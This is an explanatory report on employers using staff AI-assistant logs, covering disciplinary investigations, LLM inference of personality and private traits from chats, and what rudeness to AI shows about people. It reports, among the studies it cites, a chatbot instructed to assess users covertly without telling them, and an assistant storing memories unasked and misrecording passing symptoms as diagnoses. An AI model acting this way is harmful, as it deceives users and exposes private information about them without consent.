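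Both managers also blamed Caird for failing to report his colleagues' remarks. BT had never charged him with this failure, and its policies did not describe it as misconduct. Aitken admitted that without those remarks he would probably have found only ordinary misconduct. Smitham revived the football charge that Aitken had dropped. The tribunal awarded Caird £10,926.46, including a 10% increase to part of the award because BT handled the charges carelessly.

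BT's software retrieved the right messages, but the managers misread them. A supervisor reading prompts could easily do worse. The United fan was able to confirm what Caird meant because the message was addressed to him and his friends, but a prompt has no human recipient who could say how they took it.

Employers can still win cases that rely on stored messages. Fujitsu dismissed a worker named Duncan for messages he sent on Slack, another workplace chat program. The manager responsible had found "deliberate repeated hateful verbal abuse directed at colleagues", according to Irwin Mitchell's *Employee with ADHD dismissed for sending offensive messages*. A tribunal rejected Duncan's claim of unfair dismissal, though he won three claims that Fujitsu had failed to make adjustments for his disability. Unlike the messages the manager described, a single question to an AI assistant is neither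 repeated nor directed at another person.

### Investigating the account manager's question

The supplier now has the account manager's question about taking the client list without IT noticing. If the supplier is in Britain, it does not have to prove theft to the standard of a criminal court. Under the test from the 1978 case *British Home Stores v Burchell*, a tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated as much as was reasonable. An employer that relies on a single prompt is most likely to fail the last requirement.

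The firm should start by writing down what it thinks she may have done, in terms specific enough for her to answer and the firm to check, such as "copying the client list, or trying to, without permission, between Monday and Friday" rather than "disloyalty". If the firm thinks that asking the question was itself misconduct, it should say so separately and name the rule. In another British case, *Strouthos v London Underground*, the Court of Appeal held that an employer should normally dismiss someone only for matters it has formally charged. Australian employers have more room. According to FairWork Mate, the Full Bench in Wibmer's case accepted that they can rely on reasons missing from the dismissal letter if they have the evidence. A worker there still can't properly answer an accusation unless her employer tells her what it is.

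The allegation limits what the investigator needs to read. The investigator needs the database's export records for that week and the account manager's chats about the client list, but not her questions about her health or marriage. *Finance worker wins £8,000 payout after quitting her job* (Parkin, 2026) reports that a managing director in Clydebank went through about 30 pages of a finance worker's personal WhatsApp conversations. The firm suspended her, and she resigned. In *Ms K L Coleman v Thermoelectric Conversion Systems Ltd* (Employment Tribunal, 2026), the judge treated her resignation as an unfair dismissal.

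A wide search of a worker's logs nearly always finds something, because anyone who has used an assistant every day for a year has probably typed a few things that would look bad in a disciplinary letter. If the investigator searches until something turns up, the result depends more on the length of the search than on the worker.

The firm should copy the relevant records before its retention settings delete them, and note who made the copy and when. It should be just as careful to keep records that might clear her, such as the export log and any emails about a staff warning. It also has to keep its managers' chats with AI assistants. HR staff now use assistants to draft performance reviews and build justifications for dismissals, according to Ogletree Deakins, and a court can order an employer to produce those prompts. If a manager asks an assistant for reasons to get rid of her before anyone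 has interviewed her, her lawyer could use that log against the firm.

**Authorship.** The investigator also needs to establish who typed the words. This can be the main dispute, as in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), where the employer had dismissed a man over an anonymous email he denied sending. An assistant's log at least includes an account name, but the account manager may have pasted the question from somewhere else or left her computer unlocked at lunch. Sign-in records and the building's door records might help. The simplest check is to ask her, and if she agrees that she typed it, the investigator can move on.

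Even a narrow search should include the whole of any conversation it finds. The investigator should read what came before and after the question, look for related chats on nearby days, and check for signs of each explanation in the table. With the BT case in mind, the investigator might also list every message that supports the worker, so that the decision-maker cannot overlook it.

BT's line manager showed Caird the three exchanges on a shared screen during a 15-minute meeting, asked him nothing about them, suspended him and recommended a charge of gross misconduct. The supplier should speak to the account manager before it decides whether there is a case. "What were you working on when you asked this?" is a better opening question than "Why were you planning to steal our clients?" because it does not tell her which answer the investigator expects. She may lie, but an explanation, true or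 false, usually contains details that someone can check. If she says she was writing a warning for new staff, the investigator can ask who requested it and where the draft is.

The firm should keep a full record of what the worker says, because a summary may leave out a crucial remark. Smitham's recording of Caird's appeal meeting produced a transcript, but the tribunal received only summary notes that Copilot had generated from it.

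**Corroboration.** The investigator can now compare her account with evidence from outside the chat. If the database shows that she exported the whole list on the evening after she asked, IT finds that she sent it to her personal email, and she has accepted a job with a competitor, the firm has a strong case. The prompt helps that case because it suggests that she knew she was doing something wrong. If there was no export and her manager remembers asking her for the warning, the matter is over and someone probably owes her an apology.

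The hardest result is the one in between, where there was no export and she says she was just curious, but nobody can confirm it. The firm has not shown that she took anything or tried to. It can still tighten the controls on exporting the list, which it could have done without reading her chats. But it should not record her as a suspected thief, because an innocent person who was curious would have left the same evidence.

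Someone who did not carry out the investigation should decide the outcome, and should consider penalties short of dismissal. British tribunals ask whether dismissal fell within the range of reasonable responses, so an employer that never considered a warning is in a weak position. The firm should also check how it has treated others who did the same thing. Silvapulle and colleagues warn that discipline over AI use may look like retaliation if the firm finds the use only after the worker has complained, or if it has tolerated the same behaviour in others. If the account manager had reported her manager for bullying a month earlier, the firm would need to show that its concern about the client list was unrelated to her report.

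Someone who was not involved in the original decision should hear any appeal, and should read the charge and the original messages before reading the first manager's reasons. Smitham had not checked what BT had charged Caird with. If the account manager appeals against a finding that she copied the list, the appeal manager should decide whether she copied it. He should not uphold her dismissal for something else he finds in her chats, such as swearing.

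## Inferring personality from chat histories

The supplier investigated one thing the account manager may have done. A firm could instead give a year of her chats to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and ask how conscientious or agreeable she is. The firm would not need to find an incriminating prompt, because the model would use everything she typed, including spreadsheets.

### How chats become trait scores

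The simplest method is to paste the text into a general-purpose model with instructions. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) used a prompt that began, "As a social psychologist, your task is to analyze a written text". The prompt asked for a number from -0.5 to +0.5 for each Big Five trait and, in some versions, for the model's confidence in each number. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that those confidence figures were unreliable and that asking for them made the trait scores worse. A manager who sees "conscientiousness: low, confidence: 0.9" should therefore ignore the confidence figure.

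The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. Researchers collect text from several hundred people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, and train the model until its scores come close to the questionnaire scores. Then they test it on people left out of the training. An employer that wanted a model tuned to its own staff would need questionnaires from hundreds of them, and would then have little reason to score those workers' chats.

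Researchers check both methods against the questionnaire, in which people rate statements about themselves, such as "tends to be lazy", usually from 1 to 5. They then calculate the correlation between those ratings and the model's scores. The model is therefore predicting what people say about themselves. If a careless worker believes she is careful and the model rates her as careful, its answer counts as correct.

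Scores can also be too low or too high for everyone despite a good correlation. This matters little for ranking people, but a great deal if the employer acts on anyone who scores below a cut-off.

### What ordinary chats give away

The evidence closest to a workplace log comes from real ChatGPT histories. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 chats from 668 people. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model older than ChatGPT, to sort people into three classes on each trait. It beat random guessing in several cases but not all. For extraversion, its accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% better than the baseline.

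That 44% is a relative gain, so it means little without the baseline. The model was right about 48% of the time if the baseline was one in three, the rate for guessing among three equally common classes, or about 60% of the time if the baseline was 42% because one class was more common than the others.

Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews article on the same research, that the best accuracy for any trait was 61%. Even for that trait, the model put about two people in five in the wrong class. It predicted agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) well, but did poorly on conscientiousness, probably the trait employers most want to know about. The extraversion result is also of limited use to employers, because few people use a company assistant mainly to reflect on their relationships.

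Desmarais reports that the researchers consider the risks to individuals quite small but see major risks at scale, for instance from political propaganda. An advertiser whose guesses about a million people are slightly better than chance can make money from them, because each wrong guess costs little and the errors average out. Errors don't average out for an employer deciding about one account manager.

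An older experiment shows how much the type of conversation matters. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) randomly assigned 566 Americans to different versions of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person sent 15 messages and then completed a 60-statement questionnaire. GPT-4 scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

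One version of the chatbot had instructions to draw out the user's personality and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Its scores correlated with the questionnaire at .443 on average. Another version, which only had to get to know the user, averaged .218. The version with the plain instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which is closest to a workplace product, averaged .117, with correlations for individual traits ranging from -.004 to .209. When people used that assistant however they liked, the average was .109.

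Users found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them just as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting to know them. An employer could probably make its personality scores more accurate by having the company assistant ask personal questions, and staff might not notice. But the employer would be running a covert personality test, which is much harder to defend than reading the records of ordinary work.

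### What a correlation means for two workers

Suppose a manager wants to know which of two workers is more conscientious. If both the model's scores and the questionnaire scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the model ranks the two workers in the same order as the questionnaire is

**1/2 + arcsin(r)/π**

where arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians. To see why, take the gap between the two workers' questionnaire scores and the gap between their model scores. Over many pairs of workers, these gaps also correlate at r, and the model is right whenever both gaps have the same sign. On a graph, the gaps form an oval cloud of points. Rescaling the oval into a circle turns the two regions where the signs agree into wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing their combined angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

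When r is 0, a comparison between two people is right 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss. When r is .443, it is right about 65% of the time. When r is .117, as it is for ordinary assistant chats, it is right about 54% of the time, so a manager who relied on those chats would get about four more comparisons right out of a hundred than by tossing a coin.

### Whether newer models do better

The cleanest evidence on whether newer models do better than GPT-4 comes from two studies of the same interviews, in which American adults, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, talked about recent events in their lives. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave 518 of these interviews to three models. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

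The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o mini, score the interviews three times. Its scores were nearly identical each time, with perfect agreement on conscientiousness. If a manager ran the same chats through a model again and got the same score, that would show only that the model was consistent.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for the newer GPT-5 mini. Its best correlation was .158, again for conscientiousness, and its correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. The newer model did no better than the older one. However, the prompts differed slightly between the studies, and both models are small, cheap versions, so this is weak evidence about what the largest models can do.

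Fine-tuning helped far more than the newer model did. After training on data from four-fifths of the participants, GPT-4.1 mini reached .718 for conscientiousness and .631 for agreeableness on the rest. In organisational research, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that fine-tuned models agreed most closely with people's own ratings and off-the-shelf models least.

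The correlation of .718, which would be impressive in a workplace, comes from a single test group of about 104 people. Repeating the training with the same settings lowered the correlation for extraversion from .389 to .172, and the correlation for openness was negative both times. The sample also combined groups of people who had answered different questions. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than other people, a model could achieve a good correlation partly by recognising firefighters. In a company, a model could similarly give accountants high scores for conscientiousness because their prompts are about deadlines and reconciliations.

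Chatbots can infer personality fairly well from conversations designed to reveal it. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot about things like a recent mistake or the last time someone asked them for a favour. The correlations ran from .38 to .58, though only 33 people finished. Participants rated the chatbot's profiles as accurate as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5, but people can find their own profiles accurate even when the profiles are poor at ranking them against others.

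The strongest case for the technology comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), which used seven commercial models, without fine-tuning, to score video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came into their heads. The models' scores matched people's own ratings about as well as ratings from people who know them usually do, or better. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, and averaging them across models worked best.

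The University of Michigan's summary of that research, *Say what's on your mind*, states that the AI often did better than friends and family, but later adds that the study did not test AI against their judgements. The comparison is presumably with figures from other research. In an earlier Czech study that Di Cursi and colleagues describe, people wrote texts such as letters of complaint and apology, and their partners judged their personalities better than GPT-4 did.

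The kind of text seems to explain more of these differences than the age of the model. A model can infer more from someone talking freely about her day than from someone asking for a pivot table. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that nobody can reliably reconstruct a personality from a short chat that is mostly about a task. Most workplace chats are short and mostly about a task.

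### From a trait to conduct at work

Even with an accurate trait score, the supplier could not tell how the account manager will behave. Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007) combined many studies in *Interpersonal Deviance, Organizational Deviance, and Their Common Correlates* and found a correlation of about -.42, after adjusting for measurement error, between conscientiousness and organisational deviance, which covers everything from overlong breaks to theft. More conscientious workers tend to break fewer rules, but many careless people never steal anything.

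To predict conduct from chats, the firm has to infer personality from the chats and then conduct from personality. Under a fairly simple assumption, the correlations for these two steps multiply. If the score from ordinary assistant chats correlates with conscientiousness at .117, its correlation with organisational deviance is .117 × -.42, or about -.05. Under the ranking formula, that gives a 52% chance of correctly picking which of two workers breaks more rules. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate scores, treating the averages that Peters and colleagues found as if they applied to conscientiousness.

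| Source of the conscientiousness score | Correlation with the trait | Ranks two people correctly on the trait | Correlation with deviance | Ranks them correctly on deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chats | .117 | 54% | -.05 | 52% |
| A chatbot that draws out personality | .443 | 65% | -.19 | 56% |
| A fine-tuned model reading interviews | .718 | 75% | -.30 | 60% |
| A perfect measure of the trait | 1 | 100% | -.42 | 64% |

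Multiplying the two correlations assumes that the chat score is related to conduct only through the trait, which could easily be false. A worker who asks the assistant to help her fake a receipt may get a low score for conscientiousness, and she is also more likely to submit a fake receipt. Her score would then predict misconduct better than the table suggests. But the firm would learn more from reading her request than from her score, and it could investigate the request as a matter of conduct. Without the assumption, the two correlations barely constrain how well chats predict deviance, so the percentages in the last column are estimates, not upper limits.

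The calculation also assumes that the relationships are roughly linear and hold among the firm's own staff. Employees of one company have passed through the same hiring process and are usually more alike than a sample of strangers, which tends to weaken correlations. Many studies of deviance also rely on self-reports. Someone who wants to look good may exaggerate her conscientiousness and hide her rule-breaking, which makes the two seem more closely related than they are.

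For a rare act such as stealing a client list, even a score that ranks people fairly well would mostly pick out innocent workers.

### What people reveal without any inference

Employers can learn some private things from logs just by reading them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to examine 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The model classed 21.31% of the conversations as containing personal health information, a broad category that includes diet and sleep as well as diagnoses. A smaller share, 3.62%, carried a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they mentioned a stigmatised condition or a precise location.

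These histories came from people's own ChatGPT accounts, and most people are probably more careful at work. But if a worker had 20 chats a week with the company assistant and mentioned her health only a tenth as often as these users did, her employer would still have about 20 chats a year that mention it.

Models may also be better at estimating mental health from personal text than at estimating personality from work chats. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated people's psychiatric symptoms from a few minutes of speech. Their ratings correlated with the people's own reports at .42 on average, about as well as ratings by close friends, family and clinicians do. Work on a spreadsheet doesn't invite the disclosure that a diary does, but a worker who confides in the assistant during a bad month may leave something like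 a diary in her log.

Assistants that keep notes about their users can also record a passing remark as a lasting fact. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saved over 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request, and that it recorded temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. In a separate study of 80 users' archives, described in InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), 52% of the entries contained psychological details about the user. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana.

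That mistake is harmless, but a note that someone "suffers from anxiety" could come from a single question before a presentation, or from one about someone else. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory since the researchers collected those archives. An investigator who finds a note like this in Copilot's memory should look for the conversation it came from before believing it.

Models can also work out demographic details that people never state. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied donated histories from the same four countries. They removed every message that a filter flagged as stating a person's age, gender, religion or similar details, then had a language model guess these details from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and wrong labels. The model scored .86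 for country, .76 for gender and .51 for age group, compared with .26, .52 and .23 for always giving the most common answer. For most users whose country or gender the model got right, it had settled on the answer after the first 5 to 10% of their messages.

An employer would learn more from guesses about a worker's religion or politics than from guesses about age or gender, which are usually already in the personnel file. Among 212 Indian participants, the model scored .71 for religion and .52 for how they had voted in the 2024 election. Most firms have no good reason to want this information, and a manager who has seen a guess about someone's religion can't easily forget it, even if it is wrong.

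### Whom the models misjudge

The errors in those demographic guesses were systematic. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, largely because it treated technical questions as a sign of a male user. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. It put about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the US or Britain, partly because it treated fluent English as a sign of an American user.

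A model that relies on stereotypes to guess who someone is may also rely on them to guess her personality. Peters and colleagues compared the accuracy of their personality scores across gender, age, race, education and income, and found only a few significant differences. For instance, accuracy for conscientiousness and agreeableness differed between people with higher and lower incomes. The researchers called these results preliminary because their sample was small and they had to split people into just two groups on each characteristic.

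Their comparison did not include first language or disability, and both could matter in a workplace log. Someone writing in a second language may give short, blunt instructions because they are easier to write, and a model might score her as disagreeable. If she has a translation tool polish every prompt, the model is partly scoring the tool. A worker with dyslexia may leave spelling mistakes that look careless. An autistic worker may leave out pleasantries, and someone with an anxiety disorder may ask the assistant to check the same email four times. These are guesses about how errors might arise, and their frequency is unknown.

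Good overall accuracy would not rule out such errors. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 workers write in a second language and the scores are worthless for them. If the correlation for everyone else is .117, the figure for the whole workforce drops only to about .11, a difference nobody would notice. Suppose the model also scores those 50 people too low on agreeableness, by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). If the firm reviews anyone whose score would fall in the lowest tenth of other workers, it will review about 22% of the second-language writers, even if they are just as agreeable as their colleagues. To find a problem like this, the firm would have to test its model separately on each group, and many firms have too few workers in some groups to do so.

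### Longer histories and better models

Many of these studies used short texts or small models. An employer could run a much larger model over several years of chats, and the correlation might then differ from .117.

Some evidence supports this optimism. In the ETH Zurich study of 668 ChatGPT users, the results were best for people with longer histories, according to Desmarais. In the interview research by Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 100-word extracts were almost useless, while extracts of about 1,000 words gave correlations of roughly .2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Bad moods and unusual days are more likely to average out over a longer record.

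The gains may level off, though. Full interviews produced no better correlations than the 1,000-word extracts, and larger errors for several traits. More training data did not reliably help either. The average correlation for one of Zhu and colleagues' simpler models fell from .312 when they trained it on 82 people to .267 when they trained it on 414. They suggest the settings they used may partly explain the drop.

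A longer chat history helps more when the added months contain new information. Suppose a model scores each month of a worker's chats separately, and each monthly score correlates with her questionnaire at .117. If any two months' scores correlate with each other at c, averaging more months raises the correlation with the questionnaire towards a limit of .117/√c. That limit is .37 if c is .1, enough to rank two people correctly about 62% of the time, but only about .17, or 55%, if c is .5. An account manager who asks for the same kinds of spreadsheets and customer letters every month will probably get similar scores every month. In that case c is high, and extra years of chats mostly repeat information about her job.

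Better models could detect subtler signs of personality, and a future study of real workplace logs may well find much higher correlations with personality questionnaires. But that would improve only the inference from chats to traits, not the inference from traits to conduct. In the table, even a perfect measure of conscientiousness ranks two workers correctly on rule-breaking only 64% of the time, because conduct also depends on things like money trouble, a bad manager or an unlocked stockroom.

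## What rudeness or cruelty to an AI system says about a person

The account manager's employer may judge her without using trait scores. Her manager has read the insults she typed after the assistant merged her spreadsheets wrongly for the third time, and he may feel that he now knows what she is like. People often judge each other this way. A man who is charming to his date but vile to the waiter has shown her something about himself. Swearing at an assistant can look like a similar slip, since the account manager presumably thought nobody would see it.

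But a waiter has feelings, and the assistant may have none. To treat the two cases alike, the manager has to believe that a person can be cruel to something that feels nothing, which is a philosophical claim. He also has to believe that people who abuse AI systems tend to be worse than others in ways that matter at work, which researchers can test.

### Whether cruelty needs a victim

The philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote in 2021 that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness," according to *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026). His argument belongs to virtue ethics, which judges people by their character rather than by the rules they follow or the results they cause. If a man kicks a robot dog and laughs as it struggles to stand up, and only results matter, he has done nothing worse than risk damaging a toy. A virtue ethicist can point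 out that he enjoyed what looked like suffering, which is a fact about him whether or not the dog felt anything.

Sparrow does not think kindness to a robot can show virtue in the way that cruelty to one can show vice, and few people would call someone kind for patting a robot dog. He explains the difference through practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, which Aristotle thought every virtue required. A wise person knows that the robot gets nothing out of a pat, so patting it can't be an act of virtue. Vice doesn't require this wisdom, so an act can be vicious even if its target can't feel. If Sparrow is right, people will condemn cruelty to a robot more strongly than they praise an equal amount of kindness.

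Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, replied that vice takes practical wisdom too, because someone who sets out to harm a robot has to know its weak points. He concluded that we should judge vice and virtue symmetrically. An employer that accepts this and marks the account manager down for swearing should also give credit to a colleague who always types "please". Most managers would find that ridiculous. Sparrow could say that their reaction supports him, but it could equally mean that they think manners towards software matter little either way.

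Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to someone who has no thought of hurting anything. A man who kicks a sleeping bag believing that someone is asleep in it acts viciously even if the bag turns out to be empty, but not if he knows it is empty. If cruelty means wanting another being to suffer, or not caring that it does, then a worker who is sure that her assistant is just software has nobody in mind to be cruel to.

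A defender of Sparrow could reply that people can enjoy suffering they know is imaginary. A man who spends his evenings making a chatbot beg for mercy because he likes reading the begging is enjoying something ugly, even though he knows the chatbot is software. This is a good reply, but it probably applies to very few people. It has to exclude novelists and people who play violent games, who usually have other reasons for imagining suffering. The man differs from them because he enjoys it, and a log would record the begging but not whether he enjoyed it. The account manager wasn't imagining anyone's suffering when she tried to get her columns in the right order.

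Anthropic has written that it is "uncertain about whether or to what degree Claude has well-being" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher at the company, put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025. A worker who agrees with Fish and torments Claude for fun is taking what she considers a real risk of hurting something. The same words show much less about a worker who thinks the idea of a conscious AI is nonsense. An employer that judged people by their insults would therefore need to know what each of them believes about machine consciousness, and few employers have a good reason to ask.

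### How observers judge people who mistreat robots

Ordinary observers judge people's character by how they treat robots. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues wrote 40 short stories in which someone treats a robot well or badly, at ten levels from least to most acceptable. Each of 146 American adults recruited online read four stories from a single level and rated the person in each one for courage, justice, prudence and temperance, on a scale from 1 to 10. Average ratings were mostly between 2 and 4 at the least acceptable level and mostly between 7 and 9 at the most acceptable.

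Wang and colleagues found no support for Sparrow's asymmetry, since participants praised kindness to robots about as much as they condemned cruelty. Their main evidence is that a cubic curve, which they describe as symmetrical, fitted the ratings best. This is weak evidence, because every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, which need not be the neutral one. A simpler comparison supports them better. If people condemned more than they praised, a curve with a single bend should fit the ratings clearly better than a straight line. For courage, the bend added almost nothing, raising the share of variation explained from 48.9% to 49.2%. The result is still rough, because the three questions that measured how acceptable each act seemed agreed poorly with one another, with a reliability of .288 when researchers usually want at least .7.

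A more worrying result for an employer is that participants barely distinguished between the four virtues. Ratings for any two of them correlated at .90 or more. Wang and colleagues suspect that people were rating each character on a single scale from bad to good. The account manager's boss may judge her the same way. After reading her insults, he may trust her less with money or a difficult client, although her messages had nothing to do with either.

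The experiment also could not show whether participants judged correctly, because the people in the stories were fictional. To test that, researchers would need records of how real people treat machines and separate evidence of how those people treat others.

### Whether people who abuse AI have darker personalities

Some researchers have used personality questionnaires to study rudeness and cruelty to AI systems. Psychologists call four unpleasant traits the "Dark Tetrad": Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, often with impulsiveness) and everyday sadism. *Exploring the Dark Tetrad in Human–GenAI Relationships* (2025) is about these traits and the abuse of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance.

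Employers should not rely on this study. The journal and its publisher have since issued an expression of concern about its ethical approval. The article credits the approval to a committee at Sichuan Normal University, where the author does not work, and the university had not answered the publisher's questions when the notice appeared. The author says that a collaborator there helped to obtain it. The notice is not a retraction and contains no allegation that the data are wrong. But even a flawless study of companion chatbots would tell employers little about conduct in offices, because humiliating a chatbot that one treats as a girlfriend is very different from swearing at a spreadsheet tool.

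Reddit has a larger body of real hostile writing, though it is aimed at people. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), 114 American users filled in questionnaires about four dark traits and about trolling (deliberately provoking strangers online). They also let the researchers collect 56,892 of their comments, about 500 each. Google software scored every comment for toxicity.

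After the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they tested, none of the dark traits had a statistically reliable link with the toxicity of what people wrote. Sadistic cruelty had the highest correlation with average toxicity, at .150, while grandiose entitlement (a belief that one deserves special treatment) had a negative correlation, at -.110. Under the ranking formula used for personality scores, a correlation of .150 would let someone pick the more sadistic of two users from their comments about 55% of the time. The paper's abstract describes the link between sadism, psychopathy and toxic language more firmly than these results justify, so a manager who read only the abstract could easily overestimate it.

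Cerulli and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 114 people may have been too small. If the true correlation were .15, a study of that size would miss it about two times in three, even before any correction for multiple tests. Dark traits may therefore have a weak link to toxic writing. But only a strong link would justify conclusions about an individual, and the study would probably have detected one.

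People's reports of their own behaviour predicted the toxicity of their comments better than their trait scores did. Users who said they often posted uncivil comments did write more toxic ones, with a correlation of .260 for average toxicity, but the correlation was the same for users who said they were often the target of incivility. Some of these targets may have provoked the attacks, while others may have spent their time in hostile discussions and answered in kind. A hostile record can therefore reflect the people someone deals with as well as her temperament, and hostility in AI logs can likewise reflect an assistant that keeps failing.

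Cerulli and colleagues tried a published set of formulas for identifying dark personalities from word choice, as an employer might hope to do with software. The psychopathy formula had almost no correlation (-.026) with the nearest trait on their questionnaire, although the two define psychopathy somewhat differently.

Even if callous people are more likely to swear at their AI assistants, a manager may learn little about a worker's character from seeing them do it. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 are unusually callous. In a given month, 60% of the callous workers swear at the assistant, and so do 40% of everyone else. That makes 60 callous workers and 360 others, so a worker who swears has about a 14% chance of being callous, compared with 10% for a worker picked at random.

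An employer can draw only limited conclusions from Sparrow's asymmetry, because it concerns praise and blame, whereas evidence can't count in only one direction. With the same numbers, 40 of the 580 workers who don't swear are callous, or about 7%. If swearing raises the manager's suspicion slightly, clean language has to lower it slightly, and a firm that records only the swearing will form too low an opinion of its staff as a whole.

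Prolonged, pointless cruelty may be more informative than swearing because fewer people engage in it. If 2% of the callous workers and 0.2% of the others did it, the firm would have about four such people, and around half of them would be callous. These percentages are invented too, and the second matters most, because the callous share would fall quickly if just a few more of the other workers had a harmless reason for typing horrible things.

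### Ordinary reasons for a harsh prompt

The account manager's reason was frustration. People swear at printers and jammed drawers, and an assistant can be more maddening than either because it may apologize fluently and then repeat the same mistake. An investigator can often see this frustration in the log. If the insults begin after the third failure and stop once the columns are right, the failures explain them better than her character does.

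Abuse typed as a test can look far worse in a log than abuse typed in frustration. Before a company puts a chatbot on its website, someone should check how it responds to furious customers, and the simplest way is to type what they type. The tester's log would then contain pages of vile abuse under her own name, possibly with no chatbot failures to explain it. A manager who knew about the test would thank her, but someone who found the log two years later might not know there had been one.

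Much apparent rudeness to AI systems is only bluntness. People who have spent 20 years typing keywords into search boxes may see no reason to greet an AI system. Gu, Chen and colleagues note in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that users have adopted more direct, command-like language with language models than they use with people, and hedge less. Users may come to see short orders as more efficient, since the system answers quickly and obligingly whether or not they are polite.

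Some people may be rude to an AI system because they have read that it works. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), Dobariya and Kumar of Penn State gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude. The model got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude, about four percentage points more than when they were very polite, a difference of about two questions. GPT-4o is several generations old, and companies change how their models respond to tone, so the gap may not exist in the assistants people use at work today. Still, a worker's belief that rudeness works is enough to explain her tone. If she opens every request with an insult because a colleague told her that it improves the answers, she is following bad advice.

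The best reason not to read too much into tone comes from an experiment in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), in which people worked on a creative task with a chat partner. The partner was always GPT-4, according to Gu and colleagues, but the researchers presented it to some participants as an AI and to others as a person named Alex. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding, treated their partner more as a tool and expressed less warmth.

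The researchers assigned these labels at random, so the two groups should have been equally kind, patient and agreeable on average, and the difference in their tone came from the label. A manager who compares the account manager's prompts with her emails to colleagues should therefore expect the prompts to be colder, and that gap isn't a sign that her politeness to colleagues is fake. He could learn more by comparing her prompts with other people's.

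This does not rule out a connection with character. Even if everyone is colder to software, the people who are rudest to it could still be the ones who are rudest to their colleagues. Tey and colleagues could not test this because they put each person in only one condition. Their analysis of tone was also exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, so it needs repeating.

### Whether talking to AI changes how people treat each other

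After the creative task, Tey and colleagues asked participants to evaluate work by someone else, whom they believed to be human. People who thought they had been working with an AI gave harsher ratings. The two preregistered experiments included 1,261 people in total. In the second, the effect held even when participants believed the other person would never see the rating.

This is an example of spillover, in which habits from dealing with AI carry over into dealing with people. The effect was small, with the average ratings in the two groups differing by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked with an "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

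Gu and colleagues describe a much larger experiment by Harrell and Traeger, in which 4,171 people made over 83,000 decisions in economic games. Players could cooperate for everyone's benefit or defect to gain at the others' expense. After playing with bots that defected, people cooperated less with other humans. Playing with bots also reduced people's empathy and their willingness to see things from another's point of view, and this statistically accounted for part of the change in their behaviour. The defection result does not apply easily to an office, because a workplace assistant rarely cheats anyone out of money. The drop in empathy is more relevant, since it did not depend on the bots behaving badly.

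Gu and colleagues also review other experiments with broadly similar findings. People whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who had nothing to do with that treatment. When an artificial agent seemed socially and emotionally capable, people saw real humans as slightly less human and were more tolerant of humans being mistreated.

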